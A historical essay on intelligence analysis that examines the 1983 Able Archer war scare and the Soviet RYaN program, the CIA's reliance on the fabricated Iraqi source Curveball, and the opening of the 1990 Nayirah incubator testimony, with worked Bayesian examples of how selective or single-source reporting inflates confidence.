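A computer was meant to weigh thousands of such observations faster than analysts could. In November 1983 the planners were still arguing over what data to give it. Erich Mielke, head of the East German security service, the Stasi, had complained that year that the criteria were too narrow. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's foreign intelligence chief, told the Stasi that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN were still to come. The planners did not finish their list of 292 indicators until 1986.

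The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), a panel of outside advisers to the US president, described a more advanced computer in a secret 1990 report. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) says that the computer held 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors and calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of American power. The board's information probably came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said the computer was in the Soviet Defense Ministry, while Miles found that RYaN's developers were at a KGB research institute, so these may have been separate projects. In either case, the 45 percent figure was an estimate of relative strength, and it was evidence of an attack only to someone who already believed that the United States would strike once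 it was strong enough.

Many of the people required to supply RYaN with information thought little of it. Markus Wolf, the Stasi's foreign-intelligence chief, called it a "burdensome waste of time." Gordievsky said Soviet intelligence professionals did not take it seriously. But KGB stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. According to a later US account of Gordievsky's debriefing, the London station ignored the requests until it became clear that Moscow was serious about them. In the summer of 1983, the station sent reports that Gordievsky later thought might have added to the alarm.

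The PFIAB called this a "self-reinforcing cycle." Leaders afraid of an attack asked for signs of one, their officers sent some, and the leaders then had more reason to be afraid. Headquarters could also mistake similar reports from several capitals for independent confirmation, when they were all answers to its own questionnaire.

Collecting only signs of an attack would be a mistake even if every report were true. Suppose officers watch 20 independent indicators, each of which appears 40 percent of the time before an attack and 20 percent of the time in peace. In an ordinary peaceful month, about four will appear. Each one doubles the odds of war, so a headquarters that hears only about those four will multiply the odds by 16. But each of the 16 missing indicators should multiply the odds by 0.75 (0.6 divided by 0.8), and together they cut the odds to about a hundredth. When all 20 results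 are counted, the odds of war should fall to about a sixth of what they were. The arithmetic is the same whether a clerk, a 1980s computer or a present-day AI system adds up the reports.

The Warsaw Pact had other sources that could indicate NATO was not about to attack. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi spy at NATO headquarters in Brussels, saw no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. A general on the Soviet General Staff later said that his colleagues listened to an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear-release network and believed they would recognize a real order. Historians dispute whether such sources reassured the decision-makers.

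### The evidence for a real scare

Gordievsky first made the claim public in 1988, after defecting. He later wrote that on November 8 or 9, 1983, KGB headquarters sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at US bases, and that Moscow thought the countdown to a nuclear attack might have begun. No copy of the telegram has turned up. Gordievsky smuggled out other KGB documents, which prove that RYaN existed but do not connect it to Able Archer. He was in a position to know what headquarters told its London station, but not what the Soviet leaders believed.

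The PFIAB's evidence was mostly about what Soviet forces did. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. They found that Soviet aircraft had flown more than 36 intelligence missions against Able Archer, a higher number than for previous exercises. Helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From November 4 to 10, Soviet commanders suspended all other flights, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, though it conceded that the depth of the worry was difficult to gauge. It wrote that the United States might have placed relations "on a hair trigger."

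In 2021, the State Department's *Editorial Note* in an official history added detail by reproducing a 1989 memo by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe in 1983. According to the memo, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany received an order on November 2 to arm one squadron in every regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied throughout the force, it covered at least 108 aircraft. NSA reported a month later that the Soviet 4th Air Army had also been on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons."

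Commentators on both sides have misstated what the memo contains. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, wrote that crews had loaded real nuclear bombs onto several planes, which goes further than the memo does. One squadron had asked permission to leave off a jamming pod because of an unexpected weight and balance problem, and Perroots's analysts inferred that it was loading weapons it had never loaded before. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, rightly objected that this does not prove the weapons were nuclear. But he described the aircraft as carrying the pod, when the request to leave it off was what had made the analysts suspicious. He also wrote that Gordievsky's story, rather than new information about Soviet actions, had changed Perroots's mind years later. But the NSA report on the 4th Air Army, which arrived in December 1983, was such information, and Perroots recalled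 spending the next six months raising the subject with anyone cleared to hear it.

One Soviet document supports the idea that the exercises worried professional soldiers. In February 1984, an article in a confidential General Staff journal analyzed NATO's maneuvers of the previous year and said it was "difficult to catch the difference" between training and preparation for large-scale aggression. The journal was written for Soviet officers, so the article was not propaganda for the West. But it covered the 1983 exercises in general, and the difficulty it described doesn't show that officers mistook any exercise for an attack.

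CIA Director William Casey made a different argument in a June 1984 memo to Reagan, which the National Security Archive (2013) published. He wrote that a government that is only blustering tries to burden its opponent without burdening itself much. The Soviet armed forces had delayed a troop rotation and stopped lending trucks for the harvest. These measures were a heavy burden on the Soviets themselves, which suggested to Casey that some of the concern was genuine. They came in 1984, however, so they are better evidence of a long period of anxiety than of a panic in one week of November.

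### The evidence against it

In May 1984, the US intelligence agencies had issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment prepared faster than an ordinary NIE, that reached the opposite conclusion from the PFIAB's. They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they attributed the war talk to propaganda against US policy. They reasoned that Moscow would have alerted much more than selected air units if it had expected a nuclear attack.

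That reasoning depends on the Americans being able to detect a wider alert. In the Gulf of Tonkin, the silence of North Vietnamese radios was significant because the same listening posts had picked up plenty of traffic two days earlier. In 1983 US monitors took about a week to notice that the Soviet air forces had stopped flying, because a weekend and the November 7 holiday made the quiet look normal. The PFIAB also faulted the estimate for not specifying what a defensive alert would look like. The estimate had conceded that its information about how the Soviets read Western exercises was inadequate, but it stated its conclusion with confidence. The State Department then misrepresented the intelligence to NATO allies by having a version prepared for them that left out both this caveat and every reference to Able Archer.

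Miles argues that historians should look for Soviet perceptions in the East instead. The KGB's archives remain closed, but those of its former allies are largely open. He found in them a briefing in which the East German defense minister, Heinz Hoffmann, told his country's leader that the exercise would unfold as in earlier years. An East German military overview attributed the nuclear scenario to the aims of the exercise, not to NATO's real view of the world. The Czechoslovak military-intelligence report covered Able Archer in barely more than a page.

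These documents show that Warsaw Pact officers understood the exercise well, but none dates from the week it took place. Hoffmann gave his briefing on September 14. The Czechoslovak report is from 1984, when everyone knew that no attack had come. The East German overview is titled as a preview of Wintex/Cimex 83, a NATO exercise held in March, so it probably dates from at least eight months before Able Archer. Miles explains that the overview covers both exercises because Warsaw Pact analysts treated them as linked. Even so, it cannot show whether anyone in Moscow became nervous in November. East German and Czechoslovak officers also may not have known what the Soviet General Staff was thinking.

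The records of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, are stronger evidence. The Politburo held an emergency meeting on September 2, the day after the airliner was shot down, but at its first meeting after Able Archer, on November 15, it discussed only domestic matters. On November 24 it decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another stray foreign aircraft. Soviet doctrine required the Politburo to be involved in a preemptive strike, so its members would have heard about any credible sign of attack. Andropov might have consulted a few advisers from his sickbed, but his security detail recalled no emergency visits. Mikhail Gorbachev, his protégé, said the exercise never came up.

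Soviet officers had also not assumed the worst on the night of September 26, when a warning satellite signaled a mass launch of US missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, dismissed the alert as a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgment at once.

Miles also cites about twenty Russian memoirs and histories that discuss the period without mentioning Able Archer. Several former officials denied in interviews that there had been a scare. General Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered "great tension" but no fear of an imminent strike. The lack of any mention in the memoirs and histories makes it unlikely that the leadership was in a panic, because somebody would probably have written about it. But it is weaker evidence about the armed forces, whose officers may have known the exercise by another name. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev,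 then deputy chief of the General Staff, told an interviewer that he did not remember Able Archer, but that he had considered Autumn Forge and its airlift exercise, Reforger, the most dangerous exercises.

As for the telegram, the historian Mark Kramer thinks that KGB officers passed on rumors about the exercise, as their orders required, and that Gordievsky mistook the rumors for Moscow's view. This is plausible, and it would explain why KGB officers in Washington did not recall such a message. Miles's other main argument is that nobody would have started a war on the advice of an unfinished computer. That is true, but the KGB's stations were sending reports by hand long before the computer was ready.

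The timing of the alert might help show whether Soviet commanders were frightened, but its dates are uncertain. Miles writes that it ended on November 9, just as the exercise turned nuclear, which would be a strange moment for frightened commanders to relax. But the PFIAB says the suspension of flights lasted until November 10, and Perroots recalled that photographs revealed fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany on about November 9.

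Recent work has not settled how close the scare came to war. Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, accepted Miles's case and warned against using American documents to establish what foreign governments thought. *Reconstruyendo uno de los mitos de la Segunda Guerra Fría* (2024), a Spanish study of East German records, also treats the near-war as a myth and points to inconsistent dates and unverifiable troop movements. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 24-7 Archiving Able Archer 83* (2024) recommends reading Jones's collection of documents alongside newer scholarship, including Douglas Selvage's 2024 article on the "bureaucratic origins" of the war-scare thesis. Jones had argued in a 2017 exchange, *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed*, that many of the Soviet military's actions were still classified and might prove more alarming.

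In 2024, a federal appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original Perroots memo. The State Department then republished its history without the memo and the pages around it. The National Security Archive reposted the missing pages in November 2025, along with a CIA study of Warsaw Pact nuclear doctrine. The study does not establish how far Soviet agencies had created or used the scare for their own ends, or how far it was a real fear of imminent war.

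Another CIA memo suggested that Andropov had exaggerated the threat to win the army's support in his rise to power, and a Kremlin foreign-policy aide later said, "we scared our own people." Even if the leaders were exaggerating, officers who heard their warnings might well have believed them. On present evidence, the Politburo probably did not expect an attack in November 1983 or consider striking first. Soviet air commanders are known to have taken unusual precautions, including some with nuclear weapons, but nobody has yet produced a document that shows why.

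### Perroots's decision

On the morning of November 5, Perroots read an NSA report that Soviet air units in East Germany were on heightened alert. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that this was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of real US forces. Perroots said there was not enough evidence to justify a higher alert and advised him to keep watching. Minter left his forces as they were, and the Soviet units later returned to normal.

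Kaplan credits Perroots with seeing the danger and stopping a possible war, but by his own account Perroots knew nothing of RYaN or of the alert in the 4th Air Army, and he regarded the exercise as routine. He wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known what he learned later. The PFIAB called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed."

The extra facts could have made his advice worse. A report that the Soviets were preparing to use nuclear weapons would have been a strong argument for a US alert, unless somebody had also told him that the Soviets might be afraid. He had no such guidance because the agencies in Washington had not yet written an assessment of Soviet fears.

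There was still good reason to wait, because Minter could raise the alert the next day if more evidence came in but could not undo the impression it would make on Soviet observers. US bases were already simulating a high state of readiness called Orange, and according to Gordievsky, analysts in Moscow expected a real attack to begin from that posture. Arming real bombers during the simulation would have given the Soviets new evidence for the theory that the exercise was a cover for an attack, and their response would have given the Americans new grounds for alarm. The danger was smaller if Miles is right that Soviet commanders knew it was an exercise, but Perroots could not be sure of that.

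Waiting was also risky, because if the Soviet squadrons had been about to attack, they would have caught American aircraft on the ground. Perroots's choice to wait was reasonable because there were few warning signs, the exercise was an obvious explanation for them, and he kept watching. According to the CIA officials who reviewed his memo, Perroots worried that another officer in his position might recommend an alert, even with better intelligence.

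### Whoever was right, someone misread

If Soviet commanders really feared an attack, they misread NATO's intentions, and the 1984 estimate mistook genuine fear for propaganda. If they did not, Perroots and the PFIAB later mistook a routine show of readiness for fear. The American officials who studied the alert reached opposite conclusions from much of the same evidence. The PFIAB thought the estimate made an "especially grave error" in assuming that, because Americans knew they would not start a war, the Kremlin knew it too. The board could have made a similar error in reverse, by assuming that whatever would have frightened an American in Moscow had frightened the Russians.

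Reagan seems to have held both views. On November 18, 1983, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to do it. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, said in 1988 that Reagan had been inclined to ignore the fear, whether it was paranoid or faked, and had long planned to turn to diplomacy in his second term. Kaplan quotes McFarlane as later recalling that Reagan read Gordievsky's reports with "genuine anxiety." The diary is the better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time, although it does not mention Able Archer. Torigian thinks Reagan's belief in a war scare helped lead him to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow. If so, and if Miles is right about the Kremlin, a misreading of Soviet intentions made war less likely.

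## Curveball and the fabricated source

Curveball was the code name of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer who applied for asylum in Germany in November 1999 and claimed to have helped build germ-weapons plants on trucks. He gave a detailed description of plants that did not exist, whereas the North Vietnamese messages of 1964 and the Soviet air alert of 1983 were real and analysts had to work out what they meant. When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the US case against Iraq to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003, most of the evidence for such plants came from Curveball.

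The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its March 2005 report, gives the most detailed account of how the CIA handled Curveball. The commission did not interview him or his German handlers. *The Curveball Saga* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005) draws on interviews with five senior officials of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, who had their own reputations to protect.

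### A believable story

Curveball at first told German immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and would face prison in Iraq. At a refugee center near Nuremberg, he changed his story and said he had led a team that equipped trucks to grow deadly germs, with a farm program as cover. Several hundred Iraqis were arriving in Germany each month, and a former US official who helped question about 50 of them told Drogin and Goetz that most of what they offered was "garbage." But the BND assigned Curveball two case officers and a team of scientists, who questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001.

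Curveball was convincing partly because he did not claim too much. He gave dimensions and temperature ranges for the equipment but said he did not know which microbes it was for. A BND analyst said it would have been easier to assume he was lying if he had claimed to be an expert on biological weapons.

His story also matched what his listeners already suspected. Iraq had made about 30,000 liters of anthrax and other agents before the 1991 Gulf War and had hidden this until 1995. UN inspectors had speculated since 1992 that some of the work took place in vehicles. In 1994 they stopped ice cream trucks in Baghdad but found only ice cream. A State Department analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that US specialists found the idea of a mobile Iraqi program "very appealing" because they thought germ-weapons programs were generally moving toward smaller facilities that could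 be made mobile. He called this "a built-in bias."

### Lost between Munich and Washington

The BND shared Curveball's information with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) but would not let Americans question him, saying that he hated them and spoke no English.

Curveball spoke Arabic, some English and eventually some German, and the BND wrote summaries in German. A DIA team in Munich translated the summaries into English and summarized them again, so his original wording was lost. British intelligence also received the BND's reports. Robin Butler, who led Britain's inquiry into prewar intelligence, told Drogin and Goetz that incomplete German reporting had led the British to assume that the trucks could make weapons-grade agents such as anthrax spores. Curveball had described only a liquid slurry, which was unsuitable for bombs or warheads.

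The DIA's human-intelligence service then sent almost 100 of Curveball's reports to other agencies without trying to find out whether he was telling the truth. (Drogin and Goetz count 95, and the Senate committee received 112.) Its officials told the WMD Commission that the service was only a "conduit." In their view, validating sources was a job for analysts, and a source was valid if analysts believed the information.

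The commission rejected this. Analysts can judge whether a source's story is consistent, technically plausible and in keeping with the access he claims. Intelligence officers in the field have to find out whether he really had that access, why he is talking and whether another government controls him. The CIA's clandestine service routinely tries to do this even when a foreign service holds the source. When CIA officers expressed concern in February 2003 that nobody had vetted Curveball, a DIA division chief wrote that he was "shocked" at the suggestion that he might be unreliable. Yet the DIA's own germ-weapons analysts had once written that inconsistencies compromised Curveball's reporting. The officer who collected the reports could not tell the Senate committee whether anyone had followed up on the analysts' concern.

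A few germ-weapons specialists in the CIA's weapons center controlled the reports. They compared Curveball's story with earlier intelligence, decided that it was plausible and called him "credible," meaning that the machinery he described could work. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate described him as a defector whom the agencies "deemed credible," which most readers would take to mean that he was honest. The estimate also attributed the claim about mobile plants to multiple sources, so readers could not tell how much of it depended on him.

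As his story moved up through the government, officials stated the conclusion more and more firmly.

| Date | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Intelligence agencies, joint estimate | Iraq is "probably continuing work" on biological agents |
| December 2000 | Intelligence agencies, joint assessment | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons center | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
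| September 2002 | CIA Director George Tenet, to senators | "We know" that Iraq has mobile production units |
| October 2002 | Intelligence agencies, joint estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons ("high confidence") |

The BND had finished questioning Curveball by September 2001, so he gave analysts no reason to become more certain after that. Drogin and Goetz found that the CIA had calculated the maximum output of seven mobile plants running nonstop for six months. A CIA analyst later told the Senate committee that the sentence saying Iraq has biological weapons should have begun with "we assess."

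### Four sources and one story

Powell referred to four human sources on the mobile plants. Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the plants, and the other three had supplied one each.

One of the three was another asylum seeker, who in June 2001 described germ-weapons trailers at an arms factory. He recanted in October 2003, but the DIA never recalled his report.

Another source, a former Iraqi intelligence major, came to the DIA in February 2002 through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The DIA officer who questioned him thought someone had coached him, but the DIA left this suspicion out of its March report and described him as reliable. The report covered mobile research laboratories and did not mention production. In May the DIA issued a notice that some of his information was "pure fabrication," but it did not recall the March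 report or attach the notice to it. Analysts therefore had to remember the notice and recognize that the report came from the same man. By July they were using his claims again, which went into the October estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech but did not realize that any of it came from this source.

The third source reported fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The government blacked out almost all of the Senate committee's pages on this source. The remaining text is about whether a polygraph can wrongly indicate that a truthful person is being deceptive, so the source may have failed one. Drogin and Goetz write that all three sources turned out to be frauds.

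No one has shown that these three people got their stories from Curveball. But an exile could learn from an interrogator's questions what the interrogator hoped to hear, and inspectors had been asking about mobile plants for years. If that happened, the stories had a common origin in the questioners' suspicions.

Other cases of false corroboration were clearer. CIA officials were reassured that several foreign services had judged Curveball credible, but those services were all judging the same man. The Americans in turn reassured the BND by repeatedly saying that they had three or four sources. The BND official who supervised the case watched Powell's speech on television and assumed that the Americans had satellite pictures and spies of their own. The commission also found that daily articles for the president on one topic could look like a series of confirmations even when they all came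 from one source.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a 20 percent probability) that Iraq has mobile germ plants, and that each report is three times as likely if the plants exist as if they don't.

four independent reports: 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81/4, or about 95 percent

four reports with one origin: 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or about 43 percent

In this example, counting one man as four sources is a much bigger mistake than missing a fabrication notice. Four independent reports should make an analyst 95 percent sure that the plants exist, and throwing out one of them because its source is a known fabricator would lower that only to 87 percent. If all four reports come from one man, the analyst should think it slightly more likely that the plants do not exist. If the analyst trusts him only half the time, the correction that the CIA's experimenters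 used for doubtful sources lowers the probability to about 30 percent. If he made everything up, it goes back to 20 percent.

Analysts also thought physical and technical evidence supported Curveball's account. In December 2002 an executive assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, wrote a memo listing five reasons to believe Curveball.

| Reason in the memo | What it could establish |
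|---|---|
| His reports were detailed and technical | He was an engineer, or had talked to engineers |
| Technical intelligence confirmed the facilities he described | He had seen or heard about real buildings |
| UN inspectors had found Iraqi documents on "mobile fermentation" | Iraqi officials had once considered the idea |
| US contractors had confirmed the design ("it works") | Such a plant was possible |
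| A second émigré described a mobile plant | One more unvetted person said so |

A liar who had worked in the Iraqi government could have supplied the technical detail and described the buildings as easily as an honest man, so the likelihood ratio for both is close to 1. The contractors' confirmation may have been even weaker evidence. Leitenberg (2006), in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*, concluded that the contractor had apparently only made drawings, based on what CIA staff and the contractor thought such a vehicle would need. If so, the CIA was checking Curveball's story against its own assumptions. Drogin and Goetz write instead that CIA artists worked from Curveball's sketches, in which case the drawings would not have been independent of him.

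Analysts also discounted evidence against Curveball. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the trucks took at Djerf al-Nadaf, a group of warehouses southeast of Baghdad. The analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. When searches for the trucks found nothing, the CIA wrote that this showed they were "well hidden." Like the radio silence in the Gulf of Tonkin, the failed searches should have lowered the odds that the report was true. A search can't test whether the trucks exist if analysts count both finding one and finding nothing as evidence that they do.

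### The warnings before the speech

Doubts about Curveball first arose in Germany. He had claimed that the son of his former boss, Basil Latif, ran a weapons-smuggling network, according to the blog Musings on Iraq (2011). He later told *The Guardian* that the BND confronted him with his former boss's denials, that he retracted his story and that the BND still took him seriously (DefenceTalk). This account comes from an admitted fabricator, but German officials also told Drogin and Goetz that his information was vague, mostly secondhand and impossible to confirm.

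In May 2000 the BND allowed one American, a Defense Department specialist working at the CIA, to meet Curveball. Drogin and Goetz describe the specialist as a doctor. The BND introduced him as a German. He came to test whether Curveball had been exposed to germs in an accident that had supposedly killed several of Curveball's coworkers. The test was inconclusive, but the specialist noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English. He mentioned his concerns informally at the CIA, and the weapons center's analysts agree that they heard he thought Curveball might be an alcoholic.

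In early 2001 the BND reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. CIA analysts saw this message, but analysts at other agencies did not. In April 2002 another foreign service, which Drogin and Goetz identify as Britain's MI6, told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators. But it said it was inclined to believe a significant part of his reporting, and continued to support him officially.

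The most serious warning came at a lunch in Washington in late September or early October 2002. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's operations in Europe, asked a BND representative for access to Curveball. According to Drumheller, the German replied that Curveball was "crazy," had suffered a breakdown and might be a fabricator, but that the BND would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment. In his memoir, Tenet wrote that the representative later denied using the word "fabricator" and remembered warning only that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify (Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*). Drumheller said he passed the warning to his superiors, his staff and the weapons center. He did not think it was especially important at the time, because he assumed the CIA had other evidence.

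On December 19, Drumheller's subordinate Margaret Henoch argued with the weapons center's lead analyst at a meeting that McLaughlin's assistant had called. Henoch told the commission that she had repeated the German's remarks and said that nobody should rely on Curveball. The analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed and that she had confirmed much of it on the internet. According to a participant, someone from the operations side answered that Curveball had got it from the internet too. The assistant sided with the analyst as the "master" of the case and wrote the memo listing the reasons to believe Curveball. Near the end, the memo did mention that the BND might be lowering its opinion of its source. McLaughlin told the commission that he did not remember hearing about the meeting.

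Henoch said she and Drumheller also went to James Pavitt, the head of the clandestine service, who told her she was not qualified to judge Curveball and that analysts should. Pavitt did not recall the meeting but said he would have agreed that it was up to the analysts.

The next day the BND's president wrote to Tenet. He again refused to let Americans question Curveball but agreed that the United States could use the information publicly if it protected the source. Tenet says the letter went to Drumheller and that he himself never saw it and had simply been told the Germans approved. On January 27 the CIA's station in Germany warned headquarters that nobody had been able to verify the information and that using it on such an important subject needed "the most serious consideration."

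Drumheller told the commission that when he saw a draft of Powell's speech, he crossed out Curveball's material and warned McLaughlin in person that the source might be a fabricator. He remembered McLaughlin answering, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin denied the conversation took place and said it was inconceivable that he would have let the material through after such a warning. His calendar showed no meeting. But Henoch and Pavitt remembered Drumheller telling them about the conversation around that time. McLaughlin did remember asking the lead analyst about Curveball and receiving strong assurances.

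On February 4, the day before the speech, the American who had met Curveball read the draft and finally put his concerns in an email to his supervisor. According to Drogin and Goetz, the supervisor replied that there would be a war whatever Curveball had said, and that "the Powers That Be" were probably not very interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. The supervisor later said this was only his personal opinion.

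That night Tenet called Drumheller from New York. Drumheller says the call came at about midnight, and that when he told Tenet there were problems with the German reporting, Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet says he called in the early evening to get a phone number and that Curveball never came up. Powell said no one warned him about the debate over Curveball, and the commission found no evidence that anyone had.

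The documents support part of each side's account. They show that doubts had reached McLaughlin's office by December, so it is hard to believe that he heard nothing. But the written warnings the commission quotes are much milder than the spoken ones its witnesses described. In an email before the December 19 meeting, Henoch wrote that Curveball probably had some access to some of the information and had been "embellishing, a bit." An aide could reasonably conclude from that email that the story was basically true. The commission concluded that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but perhaps not the reasons for them.

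UN inspectors had one more chance to find the mistake on February 8, when they searched Djerf al-Nadaf. Samples they took from the locked warehouse showed no trace of germ weapons. They also found that the wall in the satellite images was solid, stood six feet high and blocked the way for any truck. On March 7, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that searches had found no evidence of mobile germ plants. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later.

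### What Curveball invented and what officials added

Curveball made up the germ trucks and his part in building them. German officials say he claimed to have visited only one of the sites and to have learned about the others secondhand. They also say he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else do so. But in February 2003 Bush told Americans that "first-hand witnesses" had reported at least seven mobile factories. Powell said an eyewitness had been present when an accident killed 12 technicians, though the BND supervisor said Curveball had only heard rumors of an accident.

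The Germans may be wrong about what Curveball claimed. According to the commission, he said he had been at the site of the accident during a production run. In December 2003, the DIA officer responsible for his reports told the Senate committee that Curveball had never claimed that his project was used to make biological agents. The DIA retracted this a month later, and the officer explained that in his haste he had misread some of the reports. According to Prados, the CIA had asked for the BND's original transcripts in January 2003, and the Germans refused. Those transcripts might show whether Curveball invented the eyewitness story or someone added it while translating and summarizing.

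US officials clearly made other errors. They presented Curveball as a reliable source when his story was only technically plausible, and they presented claims that rested almost entirely on him as agreement among several sources. His claims even affected judgments on subjects he had not discussed. According to the Los Angeles Times, an analyst told the commission that much of the agencies' confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons was "built on" their confidence about its biological weapons.

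Without Curveball, the estimate would probably have been more cautious but still partly wrong. The State Department analyst told the Senate committee that, without Curveball's claims, one could honestly have said only that Iraq had a motive to build mobile plants and was trying to buy components. The commission mainly blamed the failure on the analysts' assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons, which led them to accept a single source whom no US agency had been able to question. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgments, but it did not examine how policymakers used the intelligence, as the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* points out.

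### The recall and the confession

In the spring of 2003, US-led forces in Iraq found two trailers that looked like the plants Curveball had described. When his handlers showed him photographs, he said some of the parts resembled ones he had worked on. The CIA and the DIA published a paper declaring the trailers were for germ warfare. The CIA-led Iraq Survey Group later concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

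That summer and fall, a team led by a CIA analyst who had been one of Curveball's strongest supporters investigated his background in Baghdad. They found his personnel file and interviewed about 60 relatives, friends and colleagues. He had graduated last in his engineering class, not first. He had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret program began. The supposed designers of the plants had never heard of him. Relatives said he had been outside Iraq at the time of the 1998 accident, and travel records later confirmed it.

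By the end of October, the investigators had told the head of the survey group that Curveball's reports were "all false." The team leader's office director in Washington accused him of "making waves," and he had to leave the weapons center. Senior CIA managers wanted to wait before disowning Curveball, partly because they feared he might turn out to be right. David Kay, who led the search for weapons, said he told Tenet in December 2003 that Curveball was a liar, and CIA officials confirmed the exchange.

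The BND finally let a CIA officer question Curveball in March 2004. The officer showed him satellite pictures of the wall. Curveball suggested the pictures were doctored or the officer was mistaken, and eventually stopped answering. In May, 14 months after the invasion, the CIA notified its stations that he appeared to be fabricating, and the agencies recalled his reports.

Curveball insisted his story was true until February 2011, when he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made it up (Chulov and Pidd, *Defector admits to WMD lies that triggered Iraq war*, 2011). He said he had seen a chance to "fabricate something to topple the regime" and was proud of it, according to the *Deccan Herald*. In response, Powell blamed the CIA and the DIA for not telling him that the source was unreliable (*Maldives Independent*, *Former senior US officials admit Iraqi WMD source was unreliable*, 2011).

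Curveball's claim that he lied to bring down Saddam Hussein is doubtful. The CIA thought that he had wanted to stay in Germany. He first told the story while waiting for asylum, became less helpful after he received it in 2001, and said that the BND had promised to keep his information inside Germany (Watching America's *I Lied to Free My Country* (2011)). If he had hoped to bring down Saddam, he would have wanted the Americans to hear his story. CIA investigators found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had told him what to say.

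## Fabricated atrocity testimony

Curveball's story passed through several intelligence services, and a number of people noticed problems with it along the way. But when a witness speaks directly to legislators or on television, nobody validates the source, no analyst compares the story with other evidence, and no agency can record a dissent. Skeptics also risk looking callous because they seem to demand proof from victims. In February 1992 the US embassy in Kuwait complained about the "smug and cynical casting of doubt on accounts of atrocities," in a cable reprinted in Middle East Watch's *Kuwait's "Stolen" Incubators* (1992). The embassy was defending the story that Iraqi soldiers had killed babies by taking them out of incubators. Middle East Watch, a division of Human Rights Watch, had concluded almost a year earlier that the story had no basis.

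### The hearing of October 10, 1990

Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990. On October 10 a 15-year-old Kuwaiti girl, who gave her name only as Nayirah, spoke to the Congressional Human Rights Caucus in Washington. She said she had volunteered at al-Addan hospital, south of Kuwait City, and had seen armed Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators, carry off the incubators and leave the babies on the cold floor to die. Her written statement said there were 15 babies. The caucus was an informal group of members of Congress, not a committee, and she was not under oath.

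Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to the United States and belonged to the ruling family. Tom Lantos, a Democrat who co-chaired the caucus with Republican John Porter, knew who she was. He later said her father had asked him to conceal her identity to protect her family and friends. That was a good reason to withhold her surname, but Lantos could still have told the audience she was related to a Kuwaiti official.

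The public relations firm Hill & Knowlton organized the Kuwaiti side of the hearing for Citizens for a Free Kuwait, a lobbying group that got about 95 percent of its money from the Kuwaiti government. According to press reports cited by Middle East Watch, the firm received $5.6 million between August and December and had 75 people working on the account. One of them was Craig Fuller, who had been George H. W. Bush's chief of staff when Bush was vice president. Lantos and Porter also headed a human rights foundation that rented space in the firm's Washington office at a reduced rate.

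Hill & Knowlton filmed the hearing and sent a video to a distributor that served about 700 television stations. National news programs showed parts of the video that night to an estimated 35 to 53 million Americans.

### A rumor with changing numbers

The incubator rumor was circulating more than a month before the hearing. In late August a European diplomat smuggled a letter from a Kuwaiti health official out of Kuwait. Two Kuwaitis in London who publicized it said the Iraqis had taken 22 incubators. In early September Kuwait's exiled health minister said that 22 premature babies had died. Edward Gnehm, the incoming US ambassador, soon repeated this figure, which he had heard from Kuwaiti health officials. A magazine then reported that secret US cables described 22 deaths at al-Addan. Someone may have turned a count of stolen incubators into a count of dead babies. The repeated figure also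 suggests that the reports shared a source and did not independently confirm one another.

Kuwait's emir told President Bush the incubator story in late September. On October 9, the day before the hearing, Bush told reporters, "I don't know how many of these tales can be authenticated." Yet he referred to the incubators at least six times in the month before the bombing began, according to *Human Rights and Wrongs* in the London Review of Books.

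By then the number of deaths had grown. The highest figure, 312, appeared in Amnesty International's *Iraq/Occupied Kuwait* (1990).

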